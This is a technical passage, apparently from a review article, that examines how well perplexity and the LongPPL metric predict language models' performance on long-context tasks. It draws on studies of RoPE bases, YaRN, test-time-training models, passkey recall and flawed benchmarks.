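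The soft version in the middle row keeps all the tokens and weights each by how many times more likely the full text makes it, up to a maximum of 5. Dilution would predict its weaker correlations. If 1% of tokens have a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of 1, the important tokens make up 4.8% of the total weight. A difference of 4 nats on those tokens then changes the average by 0.19 nats, compared with 0.04 for ordinary perplexity and the full 4 for LongPPL.

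Fang and colleagues used the same weights to train models. With their loss function, LongCE, a model calculates the weights from its own predictions, so training needs no separate evaluator. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 32,000-token sequences from PG-19 for 200 steps with each loss. The LongEval score was 46% with LongCE and 24% with the ordinary loss, and the RULER score was 49.7 rather than 42.7. The gains were often much smaller. The RULER score rose by only 0.7 points with a different extension method, position interpolation, and by 0.6 for Mistral 7B. The extra calculations also increased the computation needed for training by about 80%.

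In these training runs, Fang and colleagues changed the weight on the key tokens and then saw task scores change. That gives the dilution argument experimental support, which the correlations can't provide. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* starts from a similar hypothesis, that models may struggle with long text partly because ordinary training gives every token the same weight.

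### Is the correlation of −0.96 reliable?

With only nine models, the correlation of −0.18 between ordinary perplexity and LongBench scores has a 95% confidence interval from −0.75 to 0.55 under the usual statistical assumptions, so the data don't rule out a fairly strong relationship. For LongPPL's correlation of −0.96, the interval runs from −0.99 to −0.82, so its relationship with the scores is probably strong even if −0.96 overstates it. The real uncertainty is larger because the intervals assume the models are independent, and related models share training data and methods.

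Ordinary perplexity was also at a disadvantage because some models split text into tokens differently. In the earlier news-sentence example, the tokenizers alone made a difference of 0.29 nats per token, seven times the difference in the dilution example. When a tested model and the evaluator have different tokenizers, LongPPL uses only key tokens that match in both. Some of its advantage could come from comparing the same pieces of text. This probably isn't the main reason for the advantage, since the soft version also matches tokens and did much worse. Comparing LongPPL with bits per byte would help settle this.

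Training a model to follow instructions can further weaken the link between perplexity and task scores, because it can greatly improve answers without making the model any better at predicting government reports. Pal and colleagues found that before this training, their models gave no meaningful answers to the Wikipedia questions. Afterward, the factor-16 model answered about 70% of the altered-number questions at lengths up to 15,000 tokens.

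The choice of evaluator also matters. The correlation with LongBench was again −0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B, but −0.79 with Mistral Large 2. Llama-3.1-8B is by far the smallest of the three evaluators, so a bigger evaluator isn't necessarily better. With only nine models, the lower figure may be partly chance. Still, LongPPL scores are comparable only if they come from the same evaluator and the same documents. The evaluator can select only tokens that it predicts reasonably well itself, so the score leaves out connections that are too difficult for it. A 2024 evaluator would therefore be a poor way to find the limits of a much stronger model from 2026.

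The selection rules probably also favour retrieval over other uses of distant text. A token qualifies if it is unlikely given the recent text but fairly likely given the full text. In a government report, many such tokens are probably names, figures and technical terms from earlier sections. LongPPL may therefore work much like a retrieval test made from natural text, which would help explain why it agrees with LongEval and RULER. It may be a weaker measure of whether a model can weigh up an argument that runs through a whole report.

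LongPPL has also predicted accuracy less well than ordinary perplexity. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B on primary-school maths solutions written in 14 styles, and wanted to predict which style would produce the best model. Styles with lower perplexity under the untrained model generally led to higher accuracy after training. The rank correlation between lower perplexity and higher accuracy was 0.82 for ordinary perplexity, but 0.60 and 0.62 for LongPPL.

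This is only a weak objection to LongPPL as a measure for long texts. The average solution length ranged from 9 to 879 tokens across styles, and Prasad and colleagues note that the solutions fit within the short context, so there was no distant text for the selection rules to detect. Their study also compared training texts for one model, whereas Fang and colleagues compared models on the same texts. The study by Prasad and colleagues does show that LongPPL is not better than ordinary perplexity in general, and it gives no reason to use LongPPL on short inputs.

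### Benchmark scores are imperfect too

Perplexity may disagree with a benchmark because of a flaw in the benchmark. If every model scores 100%, for example, there are no differences in score for perplexity to correlate with. Yen and colleagues tested 59 models on seven kinds of task with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, including legal summaries, questions about novels and answers with citations. Most of the models had perfect scores on the simple needle test, and artificial tests of this kind did not reliably predict performance on the more realistic tasks.

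Harder benchmarks also had problems. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher on RULER than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. On another benchmark, ∞Bench, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter version. Yen and colleagues see such results as a reason to doubt the benchmarks.

The scoring method can matter as much as the task. ROUGE, a common measure for summaries, counts how much of a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. On one of the two summarisation tasks with 128,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.3 on ROUGE and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.0. When Yen and colleagues instead had GPT-4o check which claims each summary shared with the reference, GPT-4o scored 32.9 and Llama 15.3. GPT-4o may favour its own summaries, but human checks of the method gave similar judgements. Because ROUGE missed this difference in quality, a researcher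 who used it could easily conclude, wrongly, that perplexity had failed to predict the quality of summaries.

Noise in a benchmark also limits how strongly any measure can correlate with its scores. If random error accounts for half of the variation in scores, even a perfect measure of the underlying ability would correlate with them at only about 0.71.

Yen and colleagues found that scores on their different kinds of task correlated only weakly with one another, so a single number such as perplexity or LongPPL can't track all of them closely. For quick tests during development, they recommend question answering with retrieved passages, in which the model gets one passage with the answer among many similar ones without it. Scores on this task predicted scores on the other realistic tasks better than simple needle tests did. *HELMET* also includes several artificial tests that correlated well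 with realistic tasks, such as finding one needle among many similar ones.

### When perplexity is informative

*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) was more favourable to perplexity, finding it informative about performance on long-text tasks. The study compared ways of extending the context window while holding the base model and training data fixed.

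Both this result and the near-zero correlations that Fang and colleagues found can be right. Divide the differences in mean loss between models into two parts. One comes from how well the models use distant text and has a standard deviation of σ_d. The other comes from everything else, including tokenizers, training data and model size, and has a standard deviation of σ_e. If the two parts are independent and task scores depend only on the first, the correlation between loss and task score is

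r = −σ_d / √(σ_d² + σ_e²)

Suppose σ_d is 0.015 nats. Among unrelated models, σ_e might be 0.1 nats, which gives a correlation of −0.15. Among models with the same base and training data, σ_e might be only 0.005 nats, which gives a correlation of −0.95, even though the models' ability to use distant text varies just as much. These numbers are illustrative, but −0.15 is about what Fang and colleagues found for ordinary perplexity on LongBench.

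Using the same base model doesn't always make perplexity track task scores, however. Pal and colleagues also started every model from LLaMA-13B and fine-tuned it on the same corpus, yet the truncated basis had the best perplexity and came last on most of the tasks. The change in position encoding had altered how well the model predicted text with only 512 tokens of context, so σ_e was still large. Perplexity should be most useful for comparing methods that leave short-range prediction unchanged, which an evaluator can check by scoring the models on short texts first.

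Perplexity can also correlate strongly with task scores when some models fail completely. At around 16,000 tokens, it predicts the three *Giraffe* models' scores on the altered-number questions almost perfectly, but only because one model still works and the other two have failed. It predicts scores much less well among models that all still work at a given length.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published loss figures as measures of general capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a way to compare models from different developers and inform shared safety standards. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's figures cover 13 models and a fixed set of text from its own codebase, and the loss has fallen about seven times faster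 since early 2026 than before. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how OpenAI's figure is calculated but doesn't give a context length. The tokenizer could also distort comparisons within OpenAI's series, because it changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the figures may not correct for this. Even with the context length and a correction for tokenizers, a trend across models would be weak evidence of how well they handle long input, because each model contributes a single average. A newer model could lower that average by predicting the next few words of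 a line better, without making any more use of code from 100,000 tokens earlier.

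## Models with low loss that cannot recall the text

Measuring loss and recall in the same model is more informative than comparing different models, which can't show exactly where low loss stops being accompanied by good recall. It also helps, if possible, to compare the model with a control that can only use recent text. Several groups have taken this approach since 2024, and their models failed for different reasons.

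### A rotary base that is too small

Rotary encoding turns pair i of a head's d numbers by

θᵢ = b^(−2i/d)

radians per token, where b is a constant called the base. A larger base slows every pair except the first, and it slows the last pair most. Llama 2 has a base of 10,000, and Llama 3 has 500,000.

Either raising the base or making it very small can keep a long text within the range of angles covered in training. A larger base slows the slow pairs further, so they stay in that range for longer. A very small base speeds them up enough to complete a full turn within the training length, so longer texts produce no new angles. With a base of 500 and 128 numbers per head, even the slowest pair completes a turn in about 2,850 tokens, well within Llama 2's training length of 4,096.

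In *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a small RoPE base of 500 on 32,000-token sequences. The model's perplexity on PG-19 stayed low up to 128,000 tokens, but it could not retrieve information from a text of only 1,000 tokens.

To explain this, they calculated how strongly a head prefers a matching token, whose key resembles the query, to a random one at distance m:

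average score of a matching token − average score of a random token = 2σ² × Σᵢ cos(mθᵢ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the queries and keys. At distance zero every cosine is 1, so the preference is strong. As the distance grows, the cosines start to differ from one another. If their sum is negative, a random token scores higher on average than a matching one, and the head can't find distant tokens by their content. With brief fluctuations averaged out, the sum turns negative at about 300 tokens for a base of 500 and at about 5,700 for a base of 10,000. Men and colleagues think the model with the small base therefore concentrates on nearby tokens, which is enough to keep perplexity low.

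They also calculated the smallest base for which the sum never becomes negative within a given length:

| Context length | Smallest base |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,300 |
| 4,000 | 27,000 |
| 32,000 | 640,000 |
| 128,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1 million | 510 million |

Real models can exceed this bound, which does not allow the sum to dip below zero even briefly. By this standard, Llama 2's base is too small for its training length. Men and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch with a base of 100, and it could retrieve information from about the last 500 tokens, although the smoothed sum turns negative at around 60. They point out that several layers together can reach further than one. The formula also gives all pairs equal weight, whereas Wu and colleagues found that trained models rely mostly on a limited range of slowly rotating pairs.

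The bound was still a good guide to fine-tuning results. When Men and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B at 32,000 tokens with different bases, perplexity hardly changed, but accuracy on the LongEval retrieval task fell sharply for bases below the bound. Perplexity was lowest at a base of 200,000, so choosing the base by perplexity would have selected a model with very poor retrieval.

Unfamiliar angles can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Men and colleagues compared two models whose rotation speeds differed but kept the angles within the trained range. At 30,000 tokens, one retrieved 27% of the entries. The other, for which the sum was negative at 2,554 distances, retrieved none.

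### Rescaled positions that work like a crop

Without further fine-tuning on long text, a model using YaRN can also combine low perplexity with poor recall. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) tested a transformer with YaRN on texts up to twice its training length. As a control, they gave the model only the most recent part of each text, cropped to the training length. The results were about the same with the full and cropped texts. Perplexity stayed steady, but the model missed facts placed far from the question.

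Gelberg and colleagues attribute this to the slow pairs, which heads mainly use to match tokens by content. YaRN divides the speed of these pairs by the extension factor s. At distance m, a pair with speed θ is then off from the angle the head learned to expect by

mθ × (1 − 1/s)

which is tiny for neighbouring tokens and large for distant ones. Local prediction therefore survives, while matching over long distances suffers.

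Removing the position encoding altogether can avoid the problem. A half-billion-parameter model was trained on 14 billion tokens, then on 2 billion more at the original length after the encoding was removed from every layer. A transformer can still infer token order without an encoding because each token attends only to earlier ones. Within the training length, the model's perplexity matched that of a model that had kept rotary encoding throughout. At twice that length, the model without the encoding found the correct needle among several in 41.6% of trials, compared with 0.5% for the rotary model with YaRN.

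These results are about YaRN without long-text fine-tuning. Its developers did fine-tune their models, and this probably restores much of the lost recall.

### A model that keeps learning as it reads

The clearest case is the model of Tandon and colleagues (December 2025), which updates some of its weights as it reads. They introduce the idea with a transformer without attention layers, which can base each prediction only on the latest token. If it updates its weights after every token, they retain traces of the earlier text. On 128-token sequences, this brought the model's loss close to that of a transformer with full attention.

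It only worked because training had prepared the model for it. Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well as they stand. Tandon and colleagues instead looked for initial weights W₀ that predict well if the model keeps updating them:

L(W₀) = (1/T) × [ℓ₁(W₀) + ℓ₂(W₁) + … + ℓ_T(W_T₋₁)]

During training, the model updates its weights as it reads each sequence, as it does at test time. The training procedure then adjusts the initial weights, W₀, to lower the losses from that reading. The same updates barely improved the loss of a model with conventionally trained weights.

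Updating after every token would be slow and unstable, so the full-size model takes one step per batch of about a thousand tokens, using their average gradient. Within a batch, it relies on its 8,000-token attention window for the latest text. It updates only weights in MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Each block with changing weights also has a second, fixed MLP layer to preserve what the model learned in training.

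Tandon and colleagues compared this design with several others at 3 billion parameters. They trained all the models on 8,000-token stretches of web text, then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on books for each longer length. On unseen books, the model with updated weights had a lower loss than full attention at every position up to 128,000 tokens.

Most of this advantage came from early tokens, and the two models were almost level near the end of the text. The advantage was already present before token 1,000, when the model had not yet updated its weights. At that point, the two models were performing the same computation with different weights, so memory can't explain the advantage. Tandon and colleagues suggest that fixed weights have to suit everything that may come later, while their model's weights only have to suit the current batch.

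Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret the published loss curves the same way in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*. They found that the gap between the models stays roughly constant up to 8,000 tokens, whereas it should widen if one model learned more from its context. They also object that the comparison was uneven at that length, since the updated weights take up 1.29 GB per text on top of a 2.5 GB attention cache. This objection does not hold for longer texts. By the same arithmetic, full attention needs a cache of about 40 GB at 128,000 tokens, while the model with updated weights still needs less than 4 GB.

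The updates seem to carry useful information from beyond the window. At 128,000 tokens, the same architecture had the highest loss of all the designs with the window alone and the lowest with updates. Updating six layers of a 24-layer model gave it enough storage to keep pace with full attention as texts grew longer, but updating one or three did not.

But part of the difference must have another source, because the updates lowered the loss by 0.018 nats even when the window covered the whole text. Resetting the weights partway through a book, as Yi and colleagues did with the memory of their music models, would directly measure how much the older text contributes.

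### What the window alone would find

The same models then had to find a passkey in repetitive filler. If the passkey is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, a model that finds it whenever it is among the last 8,000 tokens, and never otherwise, should succeed in

8,000 / length of the text

of the trials. For 128,000 tokens, this is 6.25%. The table compares this prediction with the actual scores. The two hybrids combine an 8,000-token window with recurrent layers of the Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet type.

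| Text length | Predicted from window | Window only | Mamba-2 hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Updated weights | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 50% | 49% | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 26% | 26% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 6% | 99% |

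The prediction matches the results at every length, so neither the updated weights nor the recurrent layers seem to have helped the model find any passkey outside the window.

A second test hid a number in ordinary prose. From 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, the window-only model, the model with updated weights and the Mamba-2 hybrid all scored 43%, 28%, 16% and 5%. These scores differ slightly from 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, but the differences are the same for all three models, probably because they were given the same test and found the numbers that happened to lie within the window.

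The models could recall exact strings that their attention still covered. When the hidden item was a long random identifier in an 8,000-token text, the model with updated weights recovered it in 77% of trials and the model with full attention in 64%. At 128,000 tokens, the model with full attention still recovered it in 64% of trials, but the model with updated weights did so in 3%.

These results are hard to reconcile with using loss as a measure of recall. At 128,000 tokens, the two hybrids had much higher loss than full attention, but the model with updated weights did not. Yet the hybrids and the model with updated weights found passkeys equally rarely. The model with updated weights had the lowest loss of all and missed 94% of the passkeys, while full attention, with slightly higher loss, missed 1%.

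The updates could easily lose a passkey. A passkey that takes up five tokens in a batch of a thousand supplies only 0.5% of the terms in the averaged gradient, although surprising tokens have larger gradients than ordinary ones. The resulting step makes the passkey's digits slightly more likely after the words that preceded them. Reproducing all of them later takes much more than that, and training on books rarely rewards keeping an arbitrary number for 100,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues likewise say that compression leaves out details that seem irrelevant, and passkeys are designed to be irrelevant to the surrounding text.

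A model can also keep the old text and still fail to recall it. Another of their models had full attention in every sixth layer and attention limited to a window of recent tokens in the others. It found the passkey in 88% of trials at 32,000 tokens but in only 21% at 128,000.

### Too little room, or too little reason to remember?

Updating weights does not in itself harm recall. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, added a different kind of weight update to four existing models that kept full attention. Average scores on the RULER tasks rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points on texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recall in Tandon and colleagues' model apparently suffered because the model lost access to the old tokens and the updates did not make up for that loss.

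Other designs without a full cache have had mixed results. *Modular TTT* (2026) reports steady loss past a training length of 4,000 tokens, but calls its memories "not yet reliable exact-recall mechanisms". *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) tested a model that computes its updates token by token instead of approximating them over a chunk. The model found over 90% of passkeys at eight times its training length. So poor recall isn't inevitable for a model that learns as it reads, although a passkey in filler text is about the easiest thing to recall.

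*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* found that ordinary training leaves the recall of recurrent models undeveloped. It also measured how much this worsens their performance on web text, using models with 340 million parameters. The researchers singled out tokens that complete a rare pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text, such as the second half of an unusual name. These tokens made up only 1.7% of the text.

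On these tokens, a recurrent model with an update rule called Kimi Delta Attention had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a model with full attention. The gap was 0.33 nats when the pair had last appeared at least 512 tokens earlier. On all other tokens, the recurrent model's loss was 0.02 nats lower, so its average loss over the whole text was about 0.018 nats lower even though it was worse at recall. The pairs occur naturally in the text, so the gap can't be an artefact of planting irrelevant needles.

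Fine-tuning one recurrent model on copying raised its accuracy on a repeated 4,096-token passage from 50%, about what it scored without having read the passage before, to 99.8%. The size of its state did not change, so the state had already been large enough. But the model's accuracy on text it had not seen before fell from 49% to 22%. Milder changes to training improved recall with a much smaller increase in perplexity. Still, some of what makes a model good at recall can raise its average loss, so a developer who only tries to lower that average may make recall worse.

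*Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that recurrent layers learn to recall input from more than a few hundred tokens back much more slowly than attention does, and that longer training is therefore unlikely to close the gap.

### Arithmetic with blurred positions

Models can also fail on long text when everything they need is only a few tokens away. Wu and colleagues (2026) filled long sequences with unrelated arithmetic problems, each using addition, subtraction, multiplication or whole-number division on two random numbers of one to five digits. They ran Llama-2-7B once over each sequence, with the correct answers included, and checked whether it predicted every token of each answer correctly.

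The table shows perplexity at different positions without position interpolation and with positions divided by 2 or 4.

| Positions | No interpolation | Divided by 2 | Divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,047 | 2.09 | 5.26 | 18.37 |
| 2,048 to 4,095 | 2.05 | 4.70 | 16.54 |
| 4,096 to 8,191 | over 100 | 4.39 | 15.80 |
| 8,192 to 16,383 | over 100 | – | 15.38 |

Beyond 8,192 tokens, interpolation reduced perplexity from over 100 to 15.4, and perplexity fell steadily along the text. On the answer tokens, however, it was about 16, which means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 6%. Giving each of the ten digits an equal chance would yield a perplexity of 10, so the model did worse than guessing. On a book, the same overall perplexity and falling curve might pass for successful length generalisation.

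The overall perplexity may refer mainly to the answers. The random choice of numbers and operation adds about 18 nats of unavoidable uncertainty to each problem. At roughly 16 tokens per problem, even a perfect model would have a perplexity of about 3 on the full text, yet the table shows values near 2 without interpolation. If the table covers only answers, then 15.4 and 16 are nearly the same measurement, and there was no good overall score masking bad answers. The mistake would then be treating a fall from over 100 to 15 as a recovery without checking what perplexity guessing would give.

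To add two numbers, a model has to match units with units and tens with tens. Dividing positions by 4 leaves neighbouring digits only a quarter of a step apart, which makes them harder to distinguish. Limited memory does not explain the damage, since each answer depends only on the few tokens of its own problem. The damage is just as visible at the start of the text, where perplexity rose from 2.09 to 18.37.

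Interpolation also stretches the distances over which a model attends. Wu and colleagues trained a small network on lists of eight pairs, in which the relevant pair was in the middle. On lists of sixteen, the network without interpolation attended the same number of tokens back, but with interpolation it attended twice as far back and found the middle again. This helps if the relevant distances grow with the text. Wu and colleagues found that the statistical links between words in ordinary language have a similar shape at different scales, which may be why models can still handle prose with interpolation. The distances within an arithmetic problem don't grow with the text, because each problem stays the same length however many there are.

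Llama 2's results on the arithmetic test contrast with the nearly unchanged perplexity that Chen, Wong and colleagues reported for prose. Part of the contrast may arise because their models had been fine-tuned for 1,000 steps at the new length, while Llama 2 apparently had no such fine-tuning in the arithmetic test.

### Is exact recall necessary?

Tandon and colleagues accept that their model can't find passkeys and say that recall was never the aim. People forget nearly every word of a lecture and still benefit from it years later. On this view, a model that reads a great deal should likewise keep what helps it understand later text and discard the rest. Full attention instead keeps everything, which adds computation for every new token.

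This is a good argument for uses in which distant text has small effects on many tokens, such as continuing a novel in its author's style, suggesting the next line of code from a project's conventions, or adapting to how a person likes to work. Average loss captures these effects, so the low loss of Tandon and colleagues' model is evidence in its favour.

Low loss on long texts is poor evidence that a model suits tasks that depend on one exact detail, such as finding a dose in a medical record or reusing a file name from hours earlier. For these tasks, a model that finds 6% of passkeys at 128,000 tokens is no better than one that keeps only the last 8,000 tokens, and it may be more dangerous if its fluent answers lead users to think it has read the whole text.

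Questions about the plot of a novel or the argument of a long report fall in between, and there is little evidence about them. A low loss on books doesn't show that a model has kept the plot, since it may have kept mostly style and vocabulary. Tandon and colleagues had their models write 8,000 tokens of new text, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B assigned higher probability to the updated model's continuations than to those of the full-attention model. But the models started from only 8,000 tokens of a book, all of which fit in the window. Summaries of whole books, or questions about events in early chapters, would better test what compression preserves.

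The comparison with human memory also leaves out that people can go back to their notes. A reader often doesn't know which details will matter until someone asks, and by then a model that has kept only a compressed version of the text can't look up the original. Storing just the important details exactly would solve this if a model could recognise them in time.

*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026) retracts an earlier version's report of large gains from keeping surprising tokens in a small exact cache. Almost every token near the beginning of a text is surprising, so a needle placed a tenth of the way in entered the cache at most 1% of the time. Even when the researchers made sure the needle was stored, the model recovered only about 0.06 of the 2.30 nats needed to identify it.

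Models recall text much better when they can go back to the original. In *Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens* (2026), models read compressed summaries of earlier passages and expand the ones that seem relevant into their original tokens. They found every passkey in texts of up to 50,000 words, wherever the passkey appeared. However, the original tokens have to stay in storage, so memory still grows with the text.
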